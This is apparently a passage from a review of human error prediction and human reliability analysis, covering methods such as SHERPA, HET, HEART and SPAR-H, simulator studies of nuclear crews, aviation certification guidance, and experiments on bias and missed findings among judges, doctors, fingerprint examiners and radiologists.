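Researchers can avoid relying on memory by choosing a task short enough to watch. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber (2002) tested predictions of the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. They secretly observed 75 purchases and saw nine types of error.

Three groups of 36 students tried to predict these errors after a lecture and a video on human error. One group relied on that general knowledge, one used SHERPA, and one used TAFEI, a method that maps each state the machine can be in and looks for wrong moves between states. Students using either structured method did better than those relying on general knowledge. SHERPA's users found more errors than TAFEI's, but they also raised more false alarms. Stanton and Baber considered this typical of beginners, who would rather predict too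 many errors than miss one, and they warned that an analyst who raises too many false alarms may lose credibility.

The comparison somewhat favoured students in the structured groups, who had an extra hour of training and a chart that broke the purchase into steps. Some of their advantage may have come from the chart, since it is easier to think of errors in inserting a coin when the chart lists "insert coin" as a step. In a further experiment, the students repeated their analyses, and their results correlated only moderately from one occasion to the next, at 0.4 to 0.6.

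Experts seem to do better. In 1996 Baber and Stanton compared predictions with more than 300 ticket purchases on the London Underground. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which observers saw. An expert using TAFEI predicted ten, all of which observers saw. The predictions took far less time than direct observation. But each method had only one analyst, and ticket machines are unusually easy to study. Ninety per cent of the error types appeared within the first 20 purchases, and no new ones appeared after 75. Many more types of error are possible in flying, and some may not appear in a thousand flights.

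### The Human Error Template

SHERPA's categories came from industrial plants, so much of the same team designed a method for aircraft. *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2006) presented it as a tool to help certify flight decks.

HET dispenses with the five classes of operation. The analyst checks every step against the same twelve error modes:

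- the pilot fails to carry out the step, or carries it out only in part;
- the pilot does it in the wrong direction, does the wrong task or repeats the task;
- the pilot uses the wrong control or display;
- the pilot acts too early, too late, too much or too little;
- the pilot misreads information;
- anything else.

For each credible error, the analyst describes the outcome and rates likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. That part of the flight deck fails the assessment if both ratings are high, and passes otherwise.

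The rule is simple enough for a certification official to use, but its result depends heavily on the likelihood rating. An analyst who used the ratings from the SHERPA example would pass the panel, because the heading-knob error has high criticality but only medium likelihood. If she knew from a survey that 36 of 46 pilots had made the error, she might well rate its likelihood as high, and the panel would fail. A designer working from drawings has no such survey.

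In its guidance, GAMA uses HET's list as an example of how to find errors, but tells manufacturers not to use the likelihood, criticality or acceptability ratings that come with such lists. It tells them to assume that nobody has a validated method for reliably predicting the probability of a flight-crew error. For errors in normal conditions, GAMA asks manufacturers to judge whether the consequences would be tolerable after the aircraft's safeguards have taken effect. They consider likelihood only in some cases where the safeguards can't make the consequences mild enough.

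Manufacturers still have to decide which errors to list. GAMA suggests that they may leave out mistaken use of a control that looks quite different from the intended one, such as a button instead of a knob. Taken literally, this might exclude raising the flaps instead of the landing gear, because the two levers no longer look alike, yet pilots still make that mistake. GAMA's guidance also includes any error that has already happened on similar equipment, which would put this one back on the list. The list therefore still depends on records of past incidents, which it was supposed to improve on.

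GAMA also recommends considering one error at a time, which keeps the work manageable. Ten steps with five credible errors each produce 50 single errors, but 1,125 pairs of errors on different steps. But accidents often involve such combinations, as the crash of Air Florida Flight 90 did. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, accepts that methods centred on individual error have been useful, but argues that researchers must move on to studying how whole systems fail.

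### Four methods compared

*Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) compared HET with SHERPA, Human Error HAZOP and HEIST. Human Error HAZOP adapts a technique that the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. Analysts apply guidewords such as "not done", "more than" and "later than" to each step of a task. In HEIST, they answer questions such as whether the operator could fail to act in time. HEIST is the only one of the four that also takes account of performance shaping factors.

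The researchers split 37 undergraduates into four groups, one for each method. None had experience of flying or predicting errors, and the researchers regarded them as a worst case. The students analysed the New Orleans landing twice, four weeks apart, and the researchers scored their predictions against the same survey of 46 pilots.

HET had the highest average sensitivity scores, at 0.66 and 0.65. Its users found 88% of the pilots' errors on the first attempt and 89% on the second. But together these figures imply that they also wrongly flagged 56% to 59% of the possible errors that no pilot had reported. HAZOP's users had the lowest false-alarm rate of the four groups on the first attempt, at 35%.

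Stanton and colleagues think HET did better because its error modes came partly from a review of aviation incidents, while the other three methods were developed for nuclear power and process plants. This is plausible, though the people who tested HET had also designed it. The analyst may matter at least as much as the method. The engineering graduates who used SHERPA in the earlier study averaged 0.68 and 0.71, higher than the undergraduates who used HET on the same landing. Differences in how the two studies counted errors may explain some of this gap.

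### Whether several analysts are better than one

Stanton and colleagues also pooled the predictions of six students from each group. Together, the 24 students scored 0.69 on both occasions. This was significantly better than SHERPA or HEIST alone both times, and better than HAZOP the first time, but never significantly better than HET. It was also well below the 0.9 reported for eight engineers using one method.

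The two studies evidently pooled predictions differently. On the second attempt, the pooled group had a false-alarm rate of 34%, which together with its sensitivity score implies that it predicted about 72% of the errors, fewer than individual HET users did on average. This could not have happened if the researchers had counted every error that anyone predicted, as they did with the engineers.

The rule for combining analysts' predictions affects both how many errors they find and how many false alarms they raise. If eight analysts worked independently, and each found half of the errors and wrongly flagged a fifth of everything else, a list of everything that any of them flagged would include 99.6% of the errors but also 83% of the non-errors. The list's sensitivity score would be 0.58, lower than each analyst's own 0.65. Real analysts share many of the same ideas, so both percentages would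 rise more slowly as analysts were added. A manufacturer that wants a complete list should still accept every suggestion, while one that can make only a few changes might keep the errors that several analysts named.

### Language models as analysts

These methods take a lot of expert time, and researchers have started to try language models on parts of the work. In *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, Irshad and Walsh (2024) used language models to extract errors from written accounts of accidents. They want designers of new kinds of aircraft operation to consider human error early, with less help from specialists. However, the models were used to find errors that had already happened, which is easier to check than a forecast.

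Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, had Claude Opus 4.1 do the whole analysis. The model wrote scenarios about a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, then used a method called IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how the operators might fail. Two experts in the method reviewed the result.

The experts found that the model's output showed considerable knowledge of the subject but mixed up concepts from different methods, skipped formal steps of the task analysis and did not adequately identify the operators' possible failures. *From Checklists to Chatbots* concludes that such models could help to draft scenarios and preliminary analyses, but need significant improvement before they support safety-critical work. More recent models may do better. Unlike in the cockpit and vending-machine studies, the experts judged whether the model had followed the method properly.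 An analysis can follow every step and still predict the wrong errors, which only a comparison with what operators go on to do can reveal.

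## Estimating the probability of operator error

SHERPA and HET give a designer a list of possible errors with rough ratings such as "medium". Nuclear safety analysts need probabilities, because they estimate the risk of an accident by combining the chances of everything that would have to go wrong. Suppose they expect a pipe to break once in 200 years, operators to respond wrongly to one break in 100, and a backup system to fail once in 100 attempts. All three failures should then coincide once in two million years. If the operators actually respond wrongly one time in ten, the correct figure is once in 200,000 years, however good the data on pipes are.

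Human reliability analysis estimates how likely operators are to make a particular error. The analyst first defines a human failure event precisely enough for an observer to tell whether it has happened, such as "the crew fails to isolate the leaking steam generator within 40 minutes". She then takes a nominal error probability, the chance of failing at that kind of task in ordinary conditions, and adjusts it for performance shaping factors such as time pressure or poor instructions. The result is the human error probability.

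### The HEART calculation

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British human factors specialist J.C. Williams proposed in 1985. HEART has nine general types of task, each with a nominal probability of error, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum effect. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that being unfamiliar with a task can make an error about 17 times as likely, while ill health makes it only about 1.2 times as likely.

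The analyst decides what proportion of each maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

error probability = nominal probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition.

Suppose an operator has to reset some equipment by following a written procedure, and the nominal probability of error is 0.003, or three errors in 1,000 attempts. He is short of time, which has a maximum effect of 11. The analyst judges that 40% of that effect applies, so she multiplies the nominal probability by (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. He is also under severe stress, which has a maximum effect of 2. She applies all of it, so she multiplies again by (2 − 1) × 1 + 1 = 2. Her estimate is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or three errors in 100 attempts.

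The 40% is only her opinion, and a colleague who chose 80% would get an estimate of 0.054. The maximum effects are uncertain too. Before Bell and Williams revised it, the value for stress was 1.3, which would have given about 0.02.

Bell and Williams's review also shows how thin the evidence is for many of the values. They went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error counts, at least ten participants per condition and participants who resembled the working population. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, either because new studies supported the old value or because nothing contradicted it. HEART also slightly raises the estimated error probability when a team has more people than the job needs. The only new study they found on this showed that learner drivers were more likely to fail their test when another candidate was present.

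Bell and Williams are more confident about which conditions matter than about how much they matter. They added distraction to HEART's list as a condition that multiplies the probability of error by up to 4, and were surprised that the figure was so low. In the French hospital trial by Berdot and colleagues, however, errors were only 1.06 times as common when someone interrupted the nurse. The two figures are compatible because 4 is a maximum, but an analyst using HEART has to guess how close to that a particular interruption comes.

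### THERP, SPAR-H and where their numbers came from

Several American methods descend from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and a colleague set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). THERP relies on tables of error probabilities. The analyst breaks a job into small steps and looks up the most similar listed error for each, such as misreading a digital display or operating the wrong valve.

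THERP's probability that a crew will fail to diagnose a fault depends on how long the crew has. The probability is 1.0 in the first minute, 0.1 within 20 minutes, 0.01 within 30 minutes and 0.001 within an hour. An analyst who thinks the crew has 20 minutes will therefore get an answer ten times higher than one who thinks it has 30.

THERP requires a lot of training, so researchers at a US national laboratory in Idaho developed a simpler method, now called SPAR-H. It divides tasks into diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. The analyst rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls and displays, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a fixed multiplier, so analysts don't estimate proportions as they do in HEART. For example, barely adequate time multiplies the probability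 by 10 and high stress by 2, so a crew diagnosing a fault under both has an estimated failure probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2.

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces these values to their sources. The value of 0.01 is THERP's figure for diagnosis within 30 minutes. The value of 0.001 comes from THERP's entries for simple actions and from a 1975 federal reactor safety study, which used it for operating a switch by mistake. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned* (Bye, 2018) reports that THERP's data came largely from other industries, although researchers did extensive work in the 1980s to check them for nuclear plants.

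SPAR-H's developers matched many of its multipliers to THERP entries, but they had to choose which entries to match. In 1995 they multiplied the error probability by 10 if a crew had no written procedure, although the corresponding THERP entry implied only a doubling. By 2005 the multiplier was 50, which matches a different THERP entry.

Where THERP had nothing suitable, the developers used other methods or their own judgement. In the 1995 version, poor teamwork multiplied the probability of error by 10 because they thought it was about as harmful as poor training. They later replaced poor teamwork with a broader factor, poor work processes, which multiplies the probability by 2 for diagnosis and by 5 for action.

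Boring and Blackman concede that the factors may not be independent and their effects may not multiply. Liu and Li (2014), in *Human Error Data Collection and Comparison with Predictions by SPAR‐H*, tested this in a simplified simulation of a work setting. The effect of a task's complexity depended on how much time and experience people had, so no single multiplier for complexity could be right in every case. People also made more errors than SPAR-H predicted.

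### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

Earlier evaluations of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods mostly compared the methods with one another. The International HRA Empirical Study was unusual because it compared the methods' predictions with what real crews did, as *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* explains.

*An Empirical Study of HRA Methods*, by Dang, Bye and colleagues, describes an experiment in late 2006 in which 14 crews of three licensed operators each dealt with four simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. The simulator reproduced a French reactor and had screens instead of the panels used at the crews' own plant, so the crews practised on it first.

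Thirteen teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task. They received descriptions of the accidents, some of the procedures and information about the crews' training, but not the results. The researchers who answered their questions had not seen the results either.

The accidents were of two types, each with a textbook version and a harder one. In this kind of reactor, hot water from the core flows through thin tubes inside the steam generators. In the first type of accident, a tube breaks and radioactive water leaks into the steam system. The crew must work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the second type, the steam generators receive no water and can't carry away the core's heat, so the crew must cool the core directly by pumping in water and opening relief valves to let it out.

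*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the number of crews that failed at each task, both here and in a smaller American study that followed. These are some of the results:

| Study | Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| International | Shut off a leaking relief valve that the display showed as closed | 7 of 7 |
| International | Start direct cooling before the steam generators ran dry, with false water-level readings | 7 of 10 |
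| International | Isolate the leaking generator, with no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| International | Isolate the leaking generator, textbook version | 1 of 14 |
| International | Shut off a leaking relief valve that the display showed as open | 0 of 7 |
| International | Start direct cooling before the steam generators ran dry, textbook version | 0 of 10 |
| US | Protect the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps while an unrelated fault set off many alarms | 4 of 4 |
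| US | Isolate a leaking generator just after a total loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| US | Start direct cooling when a pump falsely appeared to be supplying water | 0 of 4 |
| US | Isolate a leaking generator, textbook version | 0 of 3 |

The relief-valve task shows how much one condition can matter. Seven crews had a display showing the valve as closed, and none of them stopped the leak within the five minutes allowed. The other seven saw that it was open, and all of them stopped it in time.

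"Failed" here means a crew missed a strict target, though some crews completed the task later. In the harder feedwater accident, all seven crews that started direct cooling too late still started it within 25 minutes of the generators running dry. The failure rates are therefore higher than a plant's risk analysts would normally expect for similar events.

### What the analysts predicted

Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the teams' remaining estimates differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the tube ruptures and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. The closer agreement on feedwater may not reflect better methods, because the analysts made those predictions after seeing and discussing the crews' results on the tube ruptures, and the feedwater events all concerned the same task.

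No method gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest, so a plant could not correct for its method's bias by scaling every estimate up or down. Some analyses gave nearly the same error probability to tasks that most crews failed and tasks that no crew failed.

The analysts were better at judging which tasks were hard. As a group, they gave the highest error probabilities to the two tube-rupture tasks that crews failed most often, though they made little distinction among the five easiest. They also correctly expected the harder feedwater accident to cause crews more trouble than the textbook version.

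For the hardest tasks, however, many estimates were too low. In the harder feedwater accident, seven of the ten crews started direct cooling too late. Nearly every team had estimated the chance of this error at more than 10%, but many of the estimates were still below the range that this result supports.

Bye attributes these misses to analysts who had not worked through the accident closely enough to find the step that would cause trouble. In the harder tube rupture, a broken steam pipe and failed instruments left the crews without the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak. Most of the crews that succeeded noticed the water level rising in one generator and worked out why, instead of relying on the usual step in the procedures. An analyst who rated the procedures as good in general would have missed this problem.

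The analysts made the opposite mistake about the crews that had already missed the target for direct cooling. Many methods assign a higher chance of failure to someone who has failed at the previous related task, so the analysts often gave these crews a high chance of failing to start cooling in the following 25 minutes, but none failed. Many of the crews had probably been close to acting when the first deadline passed, so missing it was a poor reason to expect another failure.

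Even a correct estimate of 50% for the harder tube rupture would not have shown which seven of the 14 crews would fail to isolate the leaking generator. The crews differed in how they divided tasks, shared information and made decisions. These differences, which most methods do not cover, were an important cause of the variation in their performance.

The Halden researchers also found it hard to say why a crew had failed, even with video recordings, interviews and a log of every action. According to Bye, they had expected to identify the responsible factors easily, but several usually seemed to act together. A poorly written procedure might have contributed, for example, but a better-trained crew could have coped with it. If researchers can't separate these effects afterwards, an analyst probably can't give each one an accurate multiplier beforehand.

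### Differences between methods and between analysts

Almost every method in the International study had only one team, so its results could not show whether the methods or the people using them caused the disagreement. The US HRA Empirical Study was designed to separate these two causes.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes how nine teams predicted the performance of four crews, each with five licensed operators, in an American plant's training simulator. Two teams used SPAR-H and two used ASEP, a simplified form of THERP. Two used ATHEANA, which relies on detailed accounts of how an accident might unfold, and two used a set of methods from the electricity industry's research institute. The ninth used a hybrid. Unlike the analysts in the first study, these teams could visit the plant, watch a crew training and interview the trainers.

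For most events, estimates from two teams using the same method differed by a factor of ten or less. Across all nine teams, estimates differed by a factor of about 10 to 30, so much of the disagreement might remain even if every plant adopted the same method. SPAR-H seemed less consistent than the other methods, but with only two or three teams per method, this could be due to chance.

Liao and colleagues found that analysts using the same method made different decisions where its instructions were vague. Some allowed for the chance that a crew would notice and correct its own error, while others left this out to be cautious. They also disagreed about how much time the crew would need and which factor should cover a particular difficulty. One team misunderstood what counted as failure on one task.

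In interviews, some analysts asked plant staff whether operators would take a certain action, and relying too heavily on the answers sometimes made the analysis worse. Others prepared for the interviews and went through the accident step by step with the staff, which seemed to help them understand it better. But a more thorough analysis did not necessarily lead to a more accurate probability, because most methods give little guidance on turning a description of a problem into a number.

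The easiest task in the US study was isolating a leaking generator in the textbook accident. Every team ranked it easiest, but their estimates of the probability of error differed by a factor of about 1,000. Two estimates far from the rest account for much of this spread. Liao and colleagues think it shows a lack of agreement about how often a well-trained crew fails when conditions are good. This disagreement is serious because every adjustment for stress or time pressure starts from a baseline of this kind.

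As in Norway, most of the teams underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest task, which was protecting the seals of the coolant pumps. All four crews failed at it, and all the estimates except those made with ASEP were too low. One reason may be that analysts concentrated on how a crew would recognise the problem and paid too little attention to the thinking needed to carry out the response.

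An analysis can also be faulty even when its total error probability is reasonable. In one scenario, a pump falsely appeared to be supplying water, which made it hard for the crew to recognise that direct cooling was needed. Yet one ASEP team thought the crew was much more likely to make an error in carrying out the cooling than to fail to realise that it was needed. A plant that acted on this analysis might improve its controls when it should be improving its instruments or training.

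### Why rare errors resist measurement

A study can show with very few trials that an error is common. If each crew had a 10% chance of failing, all seven would fail in only one of every ten million such studies. The result for the misleading valve display is therefore strong evidence that the failure rate was much higher than 10%.

A record with no failures is weak evidence that an error is rare. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10, the chance that 14 crews all succeed is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. Fourteen successes rule out only rates above about 19% by the usual 95% standard. The researchers used a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a range of plausible rates and updates it with the results, but even this excluded only rates above about 10%. Bye writes that when all 14 crews succeeded, the researchers could not tell whether the true rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

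Risk models often need error probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 or lower. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce a run that long only about 5% of the time (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05). With 14 crews, each crew would have to do the task 214 times. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials.

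Harder accidents produce more failures, but they are also less like the events that plants expect. Forester, Kolaczkowski and colleagues pointed this out in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) in the Context of HRA Validation/Benchmarking* while the International study was under way. A scenario in which 20–50% of crews fail often requires several unrelated faults at once, which is very unlikely. The two studies therefore provide good evidence that analysts underestimate failure in extreme conditions, but almost none about whether a failure probability such as 0.001 is right for an ordinary task. For this reason, the researchers relied more on whether analysts had foreseen the difficulties that crews met than on the probabilities.

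### Simulator databases

One way to get more trials is to make each one shorter. The Halden researchers developed "micro-tasks", in which an operator looks at a display and answers a simple question in less than 20 seconds. At that speed, 3,000 answers would take less than 17 hours. In one comparison of these tests, the type of task (checking a reading or doing a calculation) affected operators' error rate more than the type of display (digital or analogue). But micro-tasks leave out the alarms, conflicting evidence and teamwork that caused most of the trouble in the simulated accidents.

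Another way to estimate error probabilities is to collect data from the simulator training that operators already do. The SACADA database, developed for the NRC, records how crews perform on individual parts of a training exercise and the conditions they faced. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has developed a similar system, HuREX, which uses simulator records to compare the number of errors with the number of opportunities to make them, a count that accident records lack.

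Bye expects such databases to be most useful for easy, frequently practised tasks, where they could eventually supply the thousands of trials needed. Rare combinations of faults seldom appear in ordinary training, so researchers will still have to stage them. He also doubts that the data can replace methods such as THERP. Someone still has to judge whether a recorded task is similar enough to the one in the risk model.

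### IDHEAS and the problem of combining factors

The NRC has also developed newer methods called IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) presented an early version, which the NRC produced with the electricity industry's research institute. The NRC later developed a more general version, IDHEAS-ECA, which Hildebrandt and Arigi asked a language model to apply.

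IDHEAS-ECA divides a task into five functions: detecting information, understanding it, making a decision, carrying out the action and coordinating between teams. An analyst picks the ways each relevant function could fail and the conditions that would make failure more likely, and the software calculates the probability of error. Several critics had complained that older methods paid too little attention to how operators think. This division makes the analyst consider understanding and decision-making separately, but she may still miss the step that confuses a crew.

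The five functions are combined on the assumption that the task fails if any one of them fails. If the chance of failing to understand the situation is 0.02 and the chance of carrying out the action wrongly is 0.01, the chance of at least one of these failures is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.03.

IDHEAS-ECA also adds the extra effects of some conditions, whereas the older HEART and SPAR-H methods multiply the factors. Suppose one condition makes an error five times as likely and another makes it twice as likely. Multiplying gives a combined factor of 10, while adding the extra effects gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. With a nominal probability of 0.003, the estimate would be 0.03 by multiplying and 0.018 by adding.

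The NRC has since reviewed the technical basis for this approach, including the use of addition, and interviewed developers of reliability methods about it. To find the right rule, researchers would need to measure error rates under each condition separately and then under both together, which requires even more trials than measuring a single rate.

### Why aviation guidance does not put a number on crew error

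Aircraft makers also use probabilities to show that their designs are safe. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), advises that a failure condition likely to destroy an airliner should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. But it states that estimating the probability of crew or maintenance errors is "not currently considered feasible".

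The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to judge whether a crew can carry out each response expected of it. Manufacturers consult pilots and human factors specialists, and test complex cases in a simulator or aircraft if necessary. If the crew can recognise the problem and deal with it without excessive workload or exceptional skill or strength, manufacturers may assume in the safety analysis that the crew will do so correctly. Otherwise, they have to change the task or the system.

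This avoids giving a precise figure for something nobody has measured well, and it gives manufacturers a reason to redesign a task that crews would find hard. But assuming that the crew will respond correctly has the same effect on the calculation as setting their error probability to zero. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and would destroy the aircraft only if the crew mishandled it. If crews mishandled it one time in 100, the fault would cause a crash once in ten million flight hours, which is 100 times the FAA's guideline rate for such an event. An analysis that assumed the correct response would leave out this risk.

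## Experiments on expert judgement and perception

In the Halden simulator, crews usually faced several difficulties at once, so the researchers could seldom tell which one had caused a failure. Psychologists who study judgement avoid this problem by giving similar groups of people the same case with one detail changed. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. Such experiments have revealed many cognitive biases, which are tendencies of judgement to err in one direction. Writers on medicine have described more than 100 that may affect doctors.

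### What Tversky and Kahneman's theory predicts

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people make judgements under uncertainty using mental shortcuts, or heuristics. These usually work, but when they fail, they tend to fail in a particular direction. The theory therefore predicts both that people will make mistakes and in which direction.

In anchoring, people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

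Base-rate neglect is the error of giving too little weight to how common something is. In 1978 researchers asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tested positive for a disease was to have it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and it detects every real case. The one person with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%. Of the 60 people asked, 11 gave this answer. The most common answer was 95%, which a person gets by subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% and ignoring how rare the disease is. When another team repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 people answered correctly.

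The theory predicts the answer "95%" much as Reason's theory predicts "yolk", but it doesn't predict who will give that answer. Fewer than half of the Harvard group did.

### Which effects survive replication

Many well-known findings in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments, but anchoring has been replicated. In 2014 a project called Many Labs repeated 13 published experiments with more than 6,000 people, and the anchoring effect was larger than in the original study. Describing outcomes as lives saved or lives lost still changed people's choices, but the effect was about half its original size. Showing people an American flag or a picture of money, which earlier studies had linked to changes in their social and political attitudes, had no detectable effect.

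A larger project in 2018 tried to replicate 28 findings and succeeded with about half. One that failed was a subtle form of anchoring, in which the number was just part of a product's name. Anchoring therefore seems reliable when people have to think about the number, but not when they only see it.

Base-rate neglect depends heavily on how the question presents the numbers. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people reason better with counts, such as "50 of 999 healthy people", than with percentages. A 2017 meta-analysis found that about 4% of people solved problems like the Harvard one when they saw percentages, and about 24% when they saw counts.

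### Judges and doctors

Most participants in the large replications were students or internet volunteers, and professionals might do better on problems from their own work. In 2001 Chris Guthrie and two colleagues tested this with 167 American federal magistrate judges, who read about a badly injured man and decided how much compensation he should get. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had little merit, since the injuries were severe, but the judges who considered it awarded an average of $882,000, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

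Irrelevant details can also mislead doctors. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on five experiments in which 265 residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed written cases based on real patients. In one experiment, the residents did significantly worse on cases that contained a striking but irrelevant detail pointing to the wrong disease than on cases without one.

Both studies used written cases, which leave out much of what happens in a courtroom or clinic. A judge at a trial hears both sides argue about the size of the award, and a doctor can order another test. The experiments show that experts can have these biases too, but not how often the biases change a real award or diagnosis.

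### Fingerprint examiners and misleading context

Researchers have come closer to real working conditions in experiments with fingerprint examiners, who compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person. The comparison should not depend on what the examiners have heard about the suspect.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. All five had agreed to be tested at some unannounced time in the following year. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. In fact, each pair came from a case in which the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who did not know about the study, had confirmed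 that the prints matched.

Although the examiners could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background, only one called the prints a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The study had no comparison group of examiners who saw their old prints again without the story about Madrid. A rough substitute is a later retest by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They gave 72 examiners pairs they had judged seven months before, with no misleading background, and the examiners repeated 89.1% of their matches. If each of the five examiners in the Madrid experiment had a 10.9% chance of changing their decision, at least four would change in only about one experiment in 1,500. The prints and time intervals differed between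 the studies, but ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation for the Madrid result.

The effect is probably much smaller in everyday work, because examiners rarely hear about a notorious mistake when they receive prints. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes another early study, in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, not far above the rate of about 10% in Ulery and colleagues' retest.

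*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) found no effect from hiding case information from examiners or removing the irrelevant parts. But a review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) counted 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines in which people's expectations had influenced their judgement. The 2025 paper still describes this research as being in its infancy.

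Dror and colleagues think context matters mainly when prints are smudged, distorted or incomplete. In their earlier laboratory work, emotional details about a crime made students more likely to see a match in unclear prints but had little effect on clear ones. A laboratory can therefore identify the cases at risk, those with poor prints and a strong hint about the answer.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson, who found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads an examiner to accept weaker evidence of a match. His analysis challenges those who defend giving examiners more context because it might make their conclusions more accurate.

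### Missing what is rare

Professionals also miss things that are plainly visible. This is best measured for things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

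In breast cancer screening, only about three mammograms in 1,000 show a cancer. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this rarity affects radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They gave the cases false names and added them slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of all cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session.

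The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues admit that rarity was not the only difference between the two settings. In the clinic, each image had only one reader, who believed that the patient was waiting for a result, whereas everyone in the laboratory knew it was a test. A better comparison was impossible because radiologists in a clinic would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

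In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The average shift in this threshold was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. The effect was no smaller among professionals than among novices.

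A higher threshold also means fewer false alarms, so the change is not simply a loss of skill. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. If these rates applied to 10,000 women, 30 of whom had cancer, the laboratory threshold would find about five more cancers but recall about 700 more healthy women.

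Laboratory studies may well exaggerate the effect. Participants are often told after each picture whether they were right, feedback that radiologists rarely get so quickly, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments that gave it. Smaller studies also reported more extreme results, a sign that some weak results may have gone unpublished. But Evans and colleagues' clinical result suggests that the effect doesn't disappear outside the laboratory.

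This weakness is the opposite of base-rate neglect. The Harvard doctors ignored how rare a disease was and so overestimated the chance that a patient had it, whereas radiologists respond to rarity so strongly that they miss cancers. The tasks differ, since the doctors read the base rate in a sentence and the radiologists learned it from thousands of images. But someone who knew only the names of the two biases could not tell whether a doctor was about to overdiagnose a rare disease or miss it.

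### Stopping after one finding

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Students also make this kind of error when they search for the letter T among Ls.

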